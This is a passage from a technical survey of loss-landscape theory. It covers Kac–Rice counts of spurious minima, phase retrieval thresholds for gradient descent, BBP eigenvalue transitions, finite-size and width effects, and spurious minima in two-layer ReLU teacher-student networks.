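L(x) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(ŷ_i, y_i),

where ℓ measures the mismatch on one example. Because L is already an average over examples, its value is the energy.

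The trick is to fix the labels first. The two labels of an example determine only the part of a_i that lies in the plane of x and v, and the other N − 2 coordinates remain independent Gaussians. Once the labels are fixed, the gradient is therefore Gaussian again, apart from its component towards the signal, which the labels determine completely. The Hessian becomes

Hessian = (1/n) Σ ℓ″(ŷ_i, y_i) b_i b_iᵀ − t I,

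where b_i is the part of a_i perpendicular to x, ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives with respect to ŷ, and t is the average of ŷℓ′. Statisticians call the sum a weighted sample covariance matrix. If every weight ℓ″ equals 1, its eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − 1/√α)² to (1 + 1/√α)², which is 0.25 to 2.25 at α = 4. Unequal weights change the shape of the histogram, and negative weights can push part of it below zero. In the p-spin loss the histogram was always a semicircle and only its position varied. Here its shape can differ from one critical point to another.

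Everything now depends on the joint distribution ν of the predicted and true labels. The average number of critical points at overlap m and energy E grows at the rate

S(m, E) = max over ν of [½(1 + log α) + ½ log(1 − m²) − ½ log A(ν) + D(ν) − α KL(ν)].

Here A is the average of ℓ′², which sets how widely the gradient varies, and D is the average logarithm of the absolute Hessian eigenvalues. The maximum runs over distributions that give energy E and zero gradient along the signal.

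The last term accounts for how improbable an unusual set of labels is. At a point chosen without looking at the data, the pairs (ŷ, y) are Gaussian with correlation m. The probability that n such pairs look like draws from ν is about exp(−n KL(ν)), where KL is the relative entropy between the two distributions. For example, if the predicted labels have half their usual variance, KL(ν) is 0.097, so at N = 100 and α = 4 the probability is about 10⁻¹⁷. Critical points with such labels can still exist because there are exponentially many places on the sphere where they could occur, but the exponent n KL(ν) grows in proportion to the number of examples.

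In 2026, Maillard and colleagues reduced the search over all distributions to solving for eight unknown numbers, which a laptop can do in about a minute when counting minima. The solution also gives the distribution ν, so the calculation predicts the labels and the Hessian spectrum at a typical critical point as well as the number of such points.

### Separating minima from saddles

To count minima, we keep only distributions ν for which the bulk of the Hessian spectrum lies above zero, as in the polynomial losses. This still includes saddles with a few downhill directions, because a few negative eigenvalues do not change the histogram of the spectrum, so the result is an upper bound on the number of minima.

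Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, proved a bound of this kind for a wide class of models, including those with several outputs, noisy labels and a penalty on the parameters. They tested it on strictly convex losses, which have at most one minimum. For these losses, the growth rate is zero for one label distribution and negative for all others, so the bound correctly locates the minimum, whereas a loose bound could have allowed exponentially many minima.

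Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli proved their formula for the average count under technical assumptions, some of which Asgari and colleagues removed. Maillard and colleagues' formula for the typical count uses the replica method and is not rigorous, and neither is the reduction to eight numbers. Both counts require α > 1 in the 2019 work because, with fewer examples than parameters, some vectors x are perpendicular to every a_i and can form a continuum of critical points. In a 2025 paper with the same main title as the 2019 one, *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, Tsironis and Moustakas extended the average count to data vectors with correlated entries.

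### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval is a test case for these formulas. In the real-valued version, the task is to recover v from the squared projections y_i², without the signs of the y_i. Since v and −v produce the same data, recovery means an overlap of 1 or −1 with v.

For Gaussian data vectors, no estimator does better than a random guess below α = 0.5 in the limit of large N. Above α = 1, exact recovery is possible with unlimited computing time. AMP recovers the signal exactly above α = 1.13, and researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do so at a lower α.

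The simplest loss is (ŷ² − y²)², but a few examples with very large y² can dominate it. Maillard and colleagues therefore use the normalised loss

ℓ(ŷ, y) = (ŷ² − y²)²/(a + y²),

which measures a relative error. They set a = 0.01 for most results. The weight of an example in the Hessian is (12ŷ² − 4y²)/(a + y²). This is never below −4, whereas the weights of the simple loss have no lower limit.

In this loss the signal creates curvature at the equator, as the matrix does in the spiked matrix-tensor model. We can calculate this curvature directly from the label distribution. The table compares a random point on the equator with an imaginary point there that reproduces every measured magnitude, for a = 0.01:

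| Point with m = 0 | Average curvature over all directions | Curvature towards the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0 | −129 |
| Perfect fit of the magnitudes | 7.1 | 7.9 |

At a random start, the loss therefore curves strongly downward along the signal direction. As the fit improves, this downward curvature disappears and eventually becomes upward. So a spurious minimum that fits the data well is harder to destabilise than one that fits them badly.

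Such minima can fit the data very well. With a = 1 and α = 3, the most numerous minima at zero overlap have a loss of about 0.096, compared with 1.93 at a random point.

### The first estimate of the threshold

In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020), Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues were the first to look for the escape mechanism of the matrix-tensor model in phase retrieval. They ran gradient descent on the simple loss from random starting points.

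To find the energy at which descent would stall without a signal, they shuffled the labels at random. At N = 16,384, the loss with shuffled labels slowly levelled off, and they took this level as the threshold energy. With the true labels, runs of about 2,000 steps behaved as follows:

- At α = 6, the loss stayed high and descent did not find the signal.
- At α = 12, descent spent a long time near the threshold energy, and only some runs recovered the signal.
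- At α = 18 and 24, descent recovered the signal quickly.

They also tracked the Hessian during a run at N = 2,048 and α = 10. When the loss reached the threshold energy, after about 1,210 steps, one eigenvalue separated from the bulk on the negative side. The loss then fell to zero. In further runs at up to N = 8,192, the eigenvector of this eigenvalue overlapped with the signal, as expected from the BBP transition.

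Sarao Mannelli and colleagues then derived an equation for the value of α at which this eigenvalue appears, assuming that the points that trap descent are marginal. The equation depends on the joint distribution of labels at those points. They obtained this distribution from an approximate replica calculation and used it to calculate a threshold of α = 13.8.

This threshold does not grow with N. Earlier guarantees for phase retrieval required n to grow faster than N by powers of log N, and the calculation suggested that gradient descent does not need these factors. But the predicted value of 13.8 was probably too high. In runs of up to 1,500 log₂N steps, about 19,500 at N = 8,192, a large fraction succeeded below α = 7. The apparent transition moved as N increased, so Sarao Mannelli and colleagues could not tell whether it would reach 13.8. They also said that the approximate replica calculation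 might be a source of error.

### The minima at zero overlap

The Kac–Rice count does not need that approximation. For the normalised loss with a = 0.01, Maillard and colleagues find that the spurious minima on the equator occupy a band of energies. The complexity is zero at the band's lowest and highest energies, and minima are most numerous at a typical energy in between. The band narrows as α increases and closes at α = 7.49. The most numerous minima remain marginal as the band narrows, and their Hessian spectrum changes little.

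We cannot tell from the closing of the band when these minima stop being minima, because the count leaves out single eigenvalues. Maillard and colleagues therefore take the label distribution that the count predicts and use random matrix theory to check whether one eigenvalue has left the bulk. Unlike in the matrix-tensor model, the random part of the Hessian depends on the signal, because the true labels appear both in the weights and in the components of the data vectors along v.

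They find that the instability spreads through the band from top to bottom:

| α | What happens on the equator as α increases (a = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 2.76 | Minima at the top of the band acquire a downhill direction that points partly towards the signal |
| 4.39 | Minima at the bottom of the band acquire one too |
| about 7.0 | The bound on minima falls below the count that includes saddles with a few downhill directions |
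| 7.49 | The bound on the number of minima shows that none are left |

The most numerous minima become unstable between the first two values. The order agrees with the curvature calculation above, where a better fit removes the downward curvature towards the signal.

The last two rows of the table depend on a condition that Maillard and colleagues added to the count. It requires the curvature in the direction of the signal to be non-negative, as it must be at a minimum. Without this condition, the count includes saddles with a few downhill directions. These remain on the equator at every finite α, so the count there never reaches zero. Cai and colleagues had already proved that the spurious minima of this loss disappear at some finite α, so the bound without the condition misses a real transition.

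Even the stronger bound does not capture every instability. The downhill eigenvector only partly overlaps with the signal, so the curvature along the signal can still be positive. The count can therefore remain positive between 4.39 and 7.49 even though the typical points it counts are saddles.

Maillard and colleagues conclude that the true trivialisation happens before 7.49. It may not happen at exactly 4.39, because their test concerns the typical Hessian at each energy. Exponentially rare minima could stay stable for longer, as they do in the matrix-tensor model.

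### How many minima a simulation could meet

At α = 6.5, the bound on the complexity of equatorial minima is about 0.007. In the simulations of Maillard and colleagues, where N = 512, this gives

exp(0.007 × 512) ≈ 36

minima on average, if we ignore the factors that the rate leaves out. At N = 10,000 the same rate gives about 10³⁰. An exponential number of minima in the theory can therefore correspond to a few dozen candidates in a simulation. Most of these candidates would also have a downhill direction, because α = 6.5 is well above 4.39.

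Success at α = 6.5 and N = 512 is thus weak evidence that gradient descent can avoid huge numbers of spurious minima. Tests at smaller α are more informative, because descent sometimes fails there and we can compare the points where it stops with the predicted minima.

### Gradient descent at N = 512

Maillard and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 2,400 simulations for each setting, each with new data and a new starting point. They used small steps to approximate gradient flow and counted a run as successful if the absolute value of the final overlap exceeded 0.99.

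An ordinary run at N = 512 would find the signal more easily than one in the large-N limit, because it can follow the early downward curvature before this fades. To suppress this effect, the simulations held the overlap fixed for the first 60,000 steps and then let the descent run freely for up to 108,000 more.

For runs that started on the equator and failed, the results match the theory in several ways:

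- The average final energy lies inside the predicted band over the whole range of α that they tested, and close to the energy at which minima are most numerous.
- At α = 3.5 and 4.5, the Hessian spectrum has the predicted shape, including its tails.
- The joint distribution of predicted and true labels is visually indistinguishable from the calculated one, although it is far from Gaussian.

The last match is the strictest test, because the calculation has no free parameters that could be fitted to the simulations. It also supports using average counts here. If rare data sets with unusual minima dominated the average, the minima in ordinary data sets would probably differ from the calculated ones.

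The success rate passes one half near α = 4, close to the value at which the most numerous minima are predicted to become unstable. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota had earlier analysed the same loss by extrapolating from different values of N, and also put the transition at about 4.0. Gradient descent therefore begins to succeed at slightly more than half the value of α at which the bound excludes minima.

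The agreement is less precise for a = 1. The theory predicts that the most numerous minima become unstable at α = 5.94, while the simulations at N = 512 show a broad transition between 4.15 and 5.20. The extrapolation by Bonnaire and coauthors gives 5.55, which is 7% below the predicted value.

The predicted threshold rises from about 4 at a = 0.01 to 5.94 at a = 1. As a grows, the normalised loss approaches the simple loss, up to a constant factor, so a higher threshold for the simple loss is plausible. But the 2020 estimate of 13.8 may still be too high, because Maillard and colleagues report that the approximate replica method gives less accurate label distributions and Hessian spectra than their count does.

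Nobody has explained why descent should end at the most numerous minima. Maillard and colleagues treat this as a working hypothesis, because no one can yet calculate the basins of attraction. One reason for caution is that gradient flow on the mixture of degrees 3 and 4 ends slightly below the energy at which minima are most numerous. A difference this small would be easy to miss at N = 512.

### Starts that already overlap with the signal

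The theory also covers points away from the equator. At fixed α, the complexity of minima decreases as the overlap m grows, and fewer examples are needed to remove them. At m = 0.4, all critical points disappear at about α = 4.55, whereas on the equator some remain at every finite α.

The minima with the lowest losses are an exception. For a = 1 and α = 3, Maillard and colleagues considered only minima with a loss of about 0.048, half the typical loss at the equator. In their calculation, none of these minima occur at zero overlap, but some occur in a band of higher overlaps. A very low training loss is therefore some evidence of overlap with the signal, even though a moderately low one is not.

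Simulated descent from a warm start, one with a positive initial overlap m₀, fits the theory less well. It succeeds at smaller α than the instability of the most numerous minima predicts, and the gap grows with m₀. This is partly because failed runs drift towards the signal before they get stuck, so the relevant minima are those at the higher, final overlap. When Maillard and colleagues use the average final overlap of the failed runs instead of m₀, the gap shrinks but does not close.

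They suggest two further causes. Dimension 512 may be too small, especially at large overlaps. Average counts may also exceed typical ones away from the equator, as they do in the spiked tensor model. A typical count should then predict a lower threshold, which would help explain the mismatch. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli gave a general formula for the typical count in 2019, but the 2026 phase diagrams use only the average.

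Even at m = 0, a positive average count does not prove that typical data sets have spurious minima. The numerical calculation could also miss a better solution. For minima, Maillard and colleagues always found the same solution from different starting values. For critical points of all kinds, they found two competing solutions in a small range of α, and the calculation jumped from one to the other near α = 3.4.

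### Robust regression

Phase retrieval is hard partly because v and −v fit the data equally well, so the loss averaged over all possible data has no slope towards the signal at the equator. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, studied losses of a single projection in more general settings. Their guarantee typically applies if the averaged loss has a unique minimum, which excludes phase retrieval.

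Earlier general results guaranteed that all local minima of the training loss have the same properties only when the number of examples n is at least a constant times N log N, where N is the number of parameters. Montanari and Saeed proved that a constant number of examples per parameter is enough.

They call the result rate trivialisation. Above the constant, the average number of minima does not grow exponentially, and every minimum has nearly the same training loss and the same distance from v. Several minima could still exist, although Montanari and Saeed expect only one. "Trivialisation" therefore has a slightly different meaning here, and it does not require minima with zero overlap to have existed below the threshold.

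Their main example is linear regression with occasional large errors. The labels are y_i = a_i·v plus noise, and x can be any vector, not only one on the sphere. The Tukey loss for an error r is

ℓ(r) = (κ²/6) · [1 − (1 − r²/κ²)³] if |r| ≤ κ, and κ²/6 otherwise.

For small errors this loss is approximately r²/2, as in ordinary regression. It is constant for errors larger than κ, so an outlier cannot move the estimate far. The flat part makes the loss non-convex. Its second derivative is 1 at r = 0 and falls to −0.8 at |r| = 0.77κ.

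The guarantee holds within a chosen distance of v. Much farther away, most errors fall on the flat part, and the calculated growth rate is positive, so other minima may exist there. Their training loss would be much higher than the good minimum's.

The proved constant is large. Montanari and Saeed's explicit condition for regression losses requires α to exceed 9(1 + 2 log α) even if all the other quantities are as favourable as possible, so α must be about 90 or more.

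They conjecture that the actual transition occurs at a much smaller α, based on the Hessian at the good minimum. The lower edge of its spectrum moves towards zero as α decreases, and the transition should occur when the edge reaches zero. For the Tukey loss, the theory breaks down when the good minimum becomes marginal, whereas in phase retrieval gradient descent starts to succeed when the spurious minima become unstable.

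To test the conjecture, Montanari and Saeed set κ = 1 and used noise that was ±0.35 for 98% of the examples and ±3.5 for the rest. They chose this noise level so that the predicted transition would be at α = 5. They then checked several consequences:

- At N = 500, the estimation error and the training loss that gradient descent reached agreed with the predictions above α = 5. Below 5, the calculation gave only an approximation.
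- With 10,000 examples, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of descent approached zero as α fell to 5.

The most direct test is whether the point gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. The simulations used 30 data sets at N = 200 for each combination of α and noise level, with gradient descent run from 30 random starts on each data set. Above the conjectured transition, all the runs on a given data set ended at the same point, up to a small numerical tolerance, while below it they ended at very different points. This change followed the predicted curve as the noise level varied.

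Agreement between 30 starts cannot exclude minima with small basins of attraction. The theory locates the edge of the Hessian's bulk but does not exclude a few eigenvalues below it, although Montanari and Saeed do not expect such eigenvalues above the transition. For α between 5 and the proved constant, the claim that all nearby minima are equivalent therefore rests on the simulations and on a numerical evaluation of the growth rate.

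## How dimension, starting point, step noise and width move the threshold

Every threshold for gradient flow so far assumes infinite N, a random starting point, infinitely small steps and a model no larger than the signal requires. No training run meets all four conditions, and in phase retrieval the size of N matters a great deal. With N = 2,048, gradient descent can recover the signal from 3.1 samples per parameter, less than half the number required in the large-N calculation.

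### A downhill direction that fades

In the matrix-tensor model, the signal's curvature relative to the noise, θ, is the same everywhere on the equator, so a downhill direction towards the signal exists either from the first step or not at all. In phase retrieval, this relative curvature depends on how well x already fits the data.

Examples with a large true projection y make the curvature towards the signal change sign, because their data vectors have the largest components in that direction. At a random start, the predicted projection ŷ is independent of y, so these examples mostly have negative weights in the Hessian. As descent fits the data, ŷ² grows where y² is large, and their weights turn positive.

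*From Zero to Hero* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024) follows this change along the descent. At each time, the joint distribution of y and ŷ determines the Hessian spectrum. A BBP calculation then gives the α above which one eigenvalue lies below the bulk, with an eigenvector that overlaps with the signal. For the normalised loss with a = 1, this α is 1.13 at the start, 5.05 at time 3 and 6.55 at the marginal minima where descent stalls.

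In the limit of infinite N, the Hessian never has an informative direction below 1.13. Between 1.13 and 6.55, descent starts with a useful direction but loses it after a finite time and gets stuck. Above 6.55, the marginal minima are saddles with one downhill direction towards the signal, and descent escapes.

An informative eigenvalue can also appear and then disappear in a loss with no spurious minima. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) studied the spectrum of the learned weight matrix in linear regression, where the Hessian is constant. The true weights are a rank-one matrix, and the inputs are strong in some directions and weak in others. Gradient flow learns the strong directions first, and an eigenvalue that reveals the true weights separates from the bulk of the spectrum. Later, the weak directions, which amplify the noise,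 widen the bulk until it absorbs this eigenvalue. Depending on signal strength, the eigenvalue may instead never appear, or appear and stay. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture from their computed curves that these are the only three cases.

### Why a finite system escapes in time

As in the matrix-tensor model, an overlap that starts near 1/√N and grows at rate c becomes large after a time of about log(N)/(2c). For infinite N this time is infinite, so the downhill direction always disappears before the overlap becomes large. For finite N, the overlap can become large first.

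The time descent needs to build up a large overlap remains close to the time it takes to get trapped, even in very high dimension, because it grows only as log N. Going from N = 512 to N = 1,000,000 raises log(N)/2 from 3.1 to 6.9, so descent needs only 2.2 times as long. Once the overlap is large, x is away from the equator, in a region where minima are rarer and easier to destabilise.

In the run with N = 2,048 and α = 3.1, the loss drops quickly as the overlap grows to about 0.4 in absolute value, and then stays on a plateau for most of the simulation. Descent slows down there at a marginal state far from the equator. The marginal minima on the equator would have trapped descent at this α, but this state still has a downhill direction. Descent eventually follows that direction to −v, which fits the data as well as v does.

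If this explanation is right, the apparent threshold should rise slowly with N. Bonnaire and colleagues measured the α needed for a given success rate at values of N from 256 to 8,192, and found that it grows like log N. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had found a gap between their calculated threshold and their simulations, and Bonnaire and colleagues attribute much of it to this effect.

Simulated success-rate curves for different N normally cross near the true transition. Because of the drift, they show no clear crossing here, and a threshold estimated from any one curve is too low.

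### Holding the overlap at zero

To remove the effect, Bonnaire and colleagues used the same procedure as Maillard and colleagues. They held the overlap at zero for the first 60,000 steps by subtracting the component of x along v after each step, then let gradient descent run freely. The method requires knowing v, so it is useful only as a diagnostic.

By the time of release, the early downhill direction is gone, and the system has to escape from a marginal minimum as it would at infinite N. The gradient there still has a small component along v, about √N times smaller than the full gradient, which is enough to start the escape if a downhill direction exists.

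With this procedure, the success rates for N = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 do cross, at about α = 5.5. Steps ten times smaller gave about 5.65, which agrees within the error bars, and extending the constrained phase beyond 30,000 steps made no difference. The table collects the thresholds for two values of the constant a:

| Samples per parameter at which … | a = 1 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| the Hessian at a random start points towards the signal | 1.13 | 2.15 |
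| constrained runs begin to succeed | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| the marginal minima become unstable, in theory | 6.55 | 4.65 |

Lowering a makes the start less informative but destabilises the minima earlier. The best loss for a random start therefore depends on N. Only the last row matters at infinite N, but the first row also matters in small systems.

For a = 1, theory and simulation still differ by about a sixth. The value 6.55 comes from inserting the labels of the constrained runs into the formula for infinite N, while an approximate replica calculation gives 6.9. Bonnaire and colleagues suspect that further finite-size effects contribute to the difference. A later Kac–Rice calculation by Maillard and colleagues put the instability at 5.94, which accounts for more than half of the gap.

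### Starting along the softest direction

Above α = 1.13, the Hessian at any random point is informative, so we can start descent from its lowest eigenvector, and the overlap does not have to grow from 1/√N. This is a form of spectral initialisation, which starts descent from an eigenvector of a matrix built from the data.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that gradient descent from such a start recovers the signal fully above α = 2.14, compared with 5.5 for the constrained runs. Between 1.13 and 2.14, it gets trapped in minima that partly overlap with v, so these minima are not spurious in the sense used here.

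Descent here runs on the same loss, with the same minima, and changing only the starting point lowers the number of samples needed by a factor of about 2.5. The new starting point has an overlap that does not shrink with N, so the gain should persist at large N, unlike the advantage that a random starting point has in small dimension.

### Transitions with a jump

In the standard BBP transition, the eigenvector's overlap with the signal rises smoothly from zero. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, worked out when it jumps instead. Add a rank-one term of strength θ to a large random matrix, and let g(λ) be the average of 1/(λ − λ_i) over the eigenvalues λ_i of the matrix without that term. An isolated eigenvalue λ, if there is one, satisfies

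g(λ) = 1/θ, and the squared overlap of its eigenvector is −1/(θ² g′(λ)).

For the semicircle, these formulas recover the eigenvalue θ + 1/θ and the squared overlap 1 − 1/θ². At the transition, the isolated eigenvalue is at the edge of the bulk, so the overlap there depends on the slope g′ at the edge, which is minus the average of 1/(λ − λ_i)². The size of this slope depends on how many eigenvalues lie near the edge.

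Suppose the density of eigenvalues vanishes like the distance to the edge raised to the power γ. The semicircle has γ = 1/2. If γ is at most 1, the slope is infinite and the overlap starts from zero. If γ exceeds 1, the slope is finite and the overlap jumps.

Bocchi and colleagues simulated, among other examples, the matrix √2·W plus a diagonal matrix. The diagonal entries are random numbers between 0 and 5 whose density vanishes quadratically at 5. The sum has the same kind of edge (γ = 2), and the formulas give a transition at θ = 3.33, where the squared overlap jumps from 0 to 0.57.

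A thin edge also matters at finite N, because a finite matrix has few eigenvalues to place there. The largest bulk eigenvalue typically falls short of the theoretical edge by a distance of order N^(−1/(1+γ)). An informative eigenvalue can then stand clear of the actual bulk while it is still inside the theoretical one. In the example, the estimate for the lowered transition is

θ ≈ 3.33 · (1 − 2N^(−1/3)),

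which is 20% below the asymptotic value at N = 1,000 and 2% below it at N = 1,000,000. A continuous transition is also blurred over a range of about N^(−1/3), but the squared overlap inside that range is itself only of order N^(−1/3). Here it is of order one. The position of the lowered transition varies from one matrix to the next by an amount of the same order, so in this range recovery succeeds on some data sets and fails on others.

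The estimate assumes that the isolated eigenvalue keeps moving linearly with θ just below the theoretical edge. Bocchi and colleagues can justify this for the matrix with a random diagonal, but they rely on simulations for weighted sums of data vectors. In both cases, averages over 10,000 matrices followed the predicted scaling.

The Hessian in phase retrieval is of the second kind, and its eigenvalue density can vanish faster than any power of the distance to the edge. With the normalised loss, an example's weight comes close to its lower limit of −4 only if y² is very large, which is exponentially unlikely for Gaussian data. With few samples, the lower edge of the Hessian spectrum has the same exponentially thin tail. The lowest bulk eigenvalue is then about 1/log N from the theoretical edge. At N = 10,000 that distance is about 0.11, compared with 0.002 for an ordinary edge, up to constant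 factors.

### Students with more units than the teacher

In *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026) found that jumps become typical when the model is wider than it needs to be. They studied a student network that learns labels generated by a teacher network. The student's output is the average of (w_k·x)² over K hidden units with weight vectors w_k, and the teacher has the same form with K* units. If both have one unit, the problem is phase retrieval. The number of units stays fixed while N goes to infinity.

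Above a threshold α, the student's Hessian at random weights has an eigenvector that overlaps with the teacher. For a one-unit teacher and a = 1, the calculated threshold is 1.13 for a student with one unit and 1.02 for a student with two, and it approaches 1.00 as the student widens. The transition is continuous for the one-unit student and discontinuous for the two-unit student.

The limit of a very wide student is simple enough to follow by hand. At random weights, the output is an average of many independent squares, so it is close to 1 for every input. Up to a common factor, the Hessian weight of an example becomes (1 − y)/(a + y), where y is now the label, the squared magnitude. The randomness of the student's own weights has dropped out. The threshold becomes

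α = K*(a + 1)/2.

When the teacher has one unit and a is close to zero, the threshold is 0.5, below which no estimator does better than a random guess. Annesi and colleagues note that the wide student reaches this threshold without matching the teacher's structure. Combining many random points removes noise that a single point would contribute, much as in averaged gradient descent for tensor PCA.

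A wider student does not always have a lower threshold. For each value of a, there is a critical width beyond which the transition becomes discontinuous and the threshold can rise slightly. At a = 0.5, for example, the equations give a threshold of 0.73 for K = 10 and 0.75 for an infinitely wide student.

Annesi and colleagues argue that, in practice, the finite-size advantage of a discontinuous transition outweighs this small loss. To estimate how low the transition can fall at finite N, they extrapolated the squared overlap from above the threshold to the point where it would vanish. This lower limit decreased with K in all the cases they show. The extrapolation relies on a conjecture about how the overlap vanishes.

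All these results describe the Hessian before training starts. They apply directly to a student that starts from the informative eigenvector, and they suggest that a wider student has a better chance of escaping early at finite N. For a random start at infinite N, however, the relevant threshold is where the marginal minima become unstable. Annesi and colleagues describe the effect of width on that threshold as an open problem.

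### Noise in the steps

Unlike the online version, multi-pass stochastic gradient descent draws the random batch for each step from the same n examples. The full loss therefore still has spurious minima, but the changing batches keep pushing x away from them.

*Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes* (Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová, 2021) compares, on phase retrieval, full-batch gradient descent, multi-pass stochastic gradient descent, a persistent variant of it, and Langevin dynamics. The stochastic variants of gradient descent recovered the signal perfectly in some parameter ranges where full-batch descent did not.

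Noise could produce this result by shortening the time that descent spends near almost flat points or by lowering the threshold itself. The second effect occurs in the matrix-tensor model, where Langevin dynamics has a lower threshold than gradient flow.

Batch noise favours the signal v in another way. In noiseless phase retrieval, every example has zero gradient at v, so the noise vanishes there. At a spurious minimum with positive loss, the individual gradients cancel only when summed over all examples, so a random batch has a nonzero gradient and the noise persists.

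Mignacco and colleagues calculated the full trajectories for large N from a warm start, so their results do not distinguish between the two effects for a random start. They also found that full-batch descent can end with a better solution after a less informed start, contrary to the lesson of spectral starts. More initial overlap is therefore not always better, and a result for one warm start may not apply to another.

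### Feature learning in two-layer networks

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) extends the Hessian argument to two-layer networks with general activation functions. The labels follow a multi-index model, meaning they depend on the input only through a few hidden directions. The network's output is a weighted average of K units, and gradient descent trains only their input weights. K and the number of hidden directions stay fixed while N and n grow in proportion.

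Some hidden directions are easy to find. Suppose there is only one, and let z be the projection of the input onto it. If some function of the label is correlated with z, the gradient points towards the direction from the start, and a wide enough network starts to learn it in a number of steps that does not grow with N. A direction is hard if the average projection onto it is zero even given the label and the projections onto all the other hidden directions. For example, if the label is a generic symmetric function of two projections z₁ and z₂, their sum is an easy direction and their difference is a hard one. The signal in phase retrieval is hard because z and −z give the same label.

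Along hard directions, training has two phases:

1. The gradients are large, and the network learns the easy directions. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps its weights remain almost perpendicular to the hard ones.
2. The gradients become small, and negative eigenvalues of the Hessian take over. Above a certain α, some of their eigenvectors overlap with the hard directions.

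The α in the second phase depends on the number of steps taken, because the first phase changes how the examples are weighted in the Hessian. Montanari and Wang calculate this α for any fixed number of steps as N goes to infinity, then let the number of steps grow. The limit is their predicted threshold for feature learning, which corresponds to the value of 6.55 in phase retrieval.

The main numerical example is a single unit with GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the rectified linear unit, learning noiseless phase retrieval. The loss is the Huber loss, quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The predicted threshold is about 6.0, while the best efficient algorithms need only 0.5 to obtain some overlap. In simulations with N from 1,000 to 4,000 and 60 runs per setting, the success rate from a random start rose near the predicted value. An optimal spectral start lowered the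 observed threshold by a factor of about 5.

A spectral method looks for an isolated eigenvalue in a matrix built from weighted data vectors, and its designer can choose the weights to make the signal stand out. Gradient descent does the same with the Hessian, but the loss, the activation function and the first phase of training fix the weights. These weights are far from optimal, which can explain the factor of 12 between 0.5 and 6.0.

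The same calculation explains a form of "grokking", in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. In one run with N = 5,000 and α = 17.5, the training loss fell early while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the unit aligned with the signal, and the gap between the two losses closed. Escape from the hard phase depends on a negative eigenvalue, so the delay grows as α approaches the threshold from above and the eigenvalue approaches the bulk.

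The theorems about the Hessian cover only a fixed number of steps, but the overlap needs a time of order log N to grow. The theorems therefore don't prove that a negative eigenvalue leads to successful learning. Montanari and Wang support that claim with a heuristic argument and the simulations.

### The best weights for several directions

For a single hidden direction, researchers already knew that a spectral method with well-chosen weights reaches the AMP threshold. When Montanari and Wang wrote, it was still an open question whether such a method exists for several directions. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026) have since proved that it does, in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*.

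Their method replaces the single number that weights each example with a small symmetric matrix T(y) that depends on the label. Earlier proofs needed these matrices, or related averages, to share the same eigenvectors, so that the problem split into independent problems with one direction each. Krzakala and colleagues removed this condition. They derived the bulk of the spectrum, located the point at which an isolated eigenvalue appears, and proved that its eigenvector then overlaps with the hidden directions. They also showed that no bounded T of any fixed size has a lower threshold than the T derived from AMP.

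The construction also has a meaning in terms of losses. For a matrix X with a few columns of length N, consider the quadratic loss

L(X) = (1/2n) Σ (Xᵀx_i)ᵀ T(y_i) (Xᵀx_i),

where x_i is the input of example i. Its Hessian is the matrix that the spectral method diagonalises, and it is the same at every X. With the sign of T reversed, the informative direction becomes the most strongly downhill one. On a sphere, this loss has no spurious minima in the optimiser's sense, as in the p = 2 case of the random polynomial, and the curvature towards the signal cannot fade during descent because it never changes.

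## Whether neural networks have such minima

The minima discussed so far all came from noise, either in random coefficients or in a limited set of examples, but a neural network can have bad minima without any noise. Its hidden units fit the data jointly, and some of them can reach a wrong arrangement that no small change improves. Researchers have described such minima in detail for networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks, they rely mostly on analogies and on observations of training runs.

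### Students and teachers with ReLU units

A ReLU unit with weight vector w turns an input x into max(0, w·x). Suppose a teacher network sums K* such units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and a student network with K units learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The population loss is half the mean squared difference between the two outputs, with no sampling noise. If the inputs are Gaussian, this loss has a closed formula. For K = K*, it is zero when the student's weight vectors equal the teacher's, in any order.

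Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this loss also has spurious minima. They use the word in the optimiser's sense. They ran gradient descent until the gradient for each unit was at most 10⁻⁹ long, and kept the points where the loss was clearly above zero. Such a point is only approximately critical, so they needed an argument that an exact minimum lies close by. Suppose the gradient there has length at most ε, every curvature is at least λ, and the third derivatives are at most B. At distance t from the point, the loss then exceeds its value at the point by at least

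−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

Once t passes about 2ε/λ, this is positive in every direction as long as ε is small enough. The computed point is therefore inside a small ball, and the loss everywhere on the ball's surface is higher than at that point, so the lowest point in the ball must be a local minimum. Safran and Shamir checked ε, λ and B with exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. In every case the minimum was within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the computed point, too close for the loss to fall to zero there.

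The proof covers student and teacher networks of equal width, from 6 to 20 units, and many cases where the student has one extra unit. It holds in any input dimension N ≥ K*. It also extends to teachers with random Gaussian weight vectors in high dimension, where such vectors are nearly perpendicular.

Gradient descent often ends in these minima. For each pair of widths, Safran and Shamir ran it from 1,000 random starts:

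| Teacher width K* | Runs ending in a spurious minimum, K = K* | The same with K = K* + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73.0% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two extra units, no run ended in a spurious minimum, for student widths up to 20.

These failures leave only a small loss. At K* = 6, the spurious minimum has a loss of 0.025, compared with 1.02 for the best constant prediction, so the student there explains more than 97% of the variation in the teacher's output.

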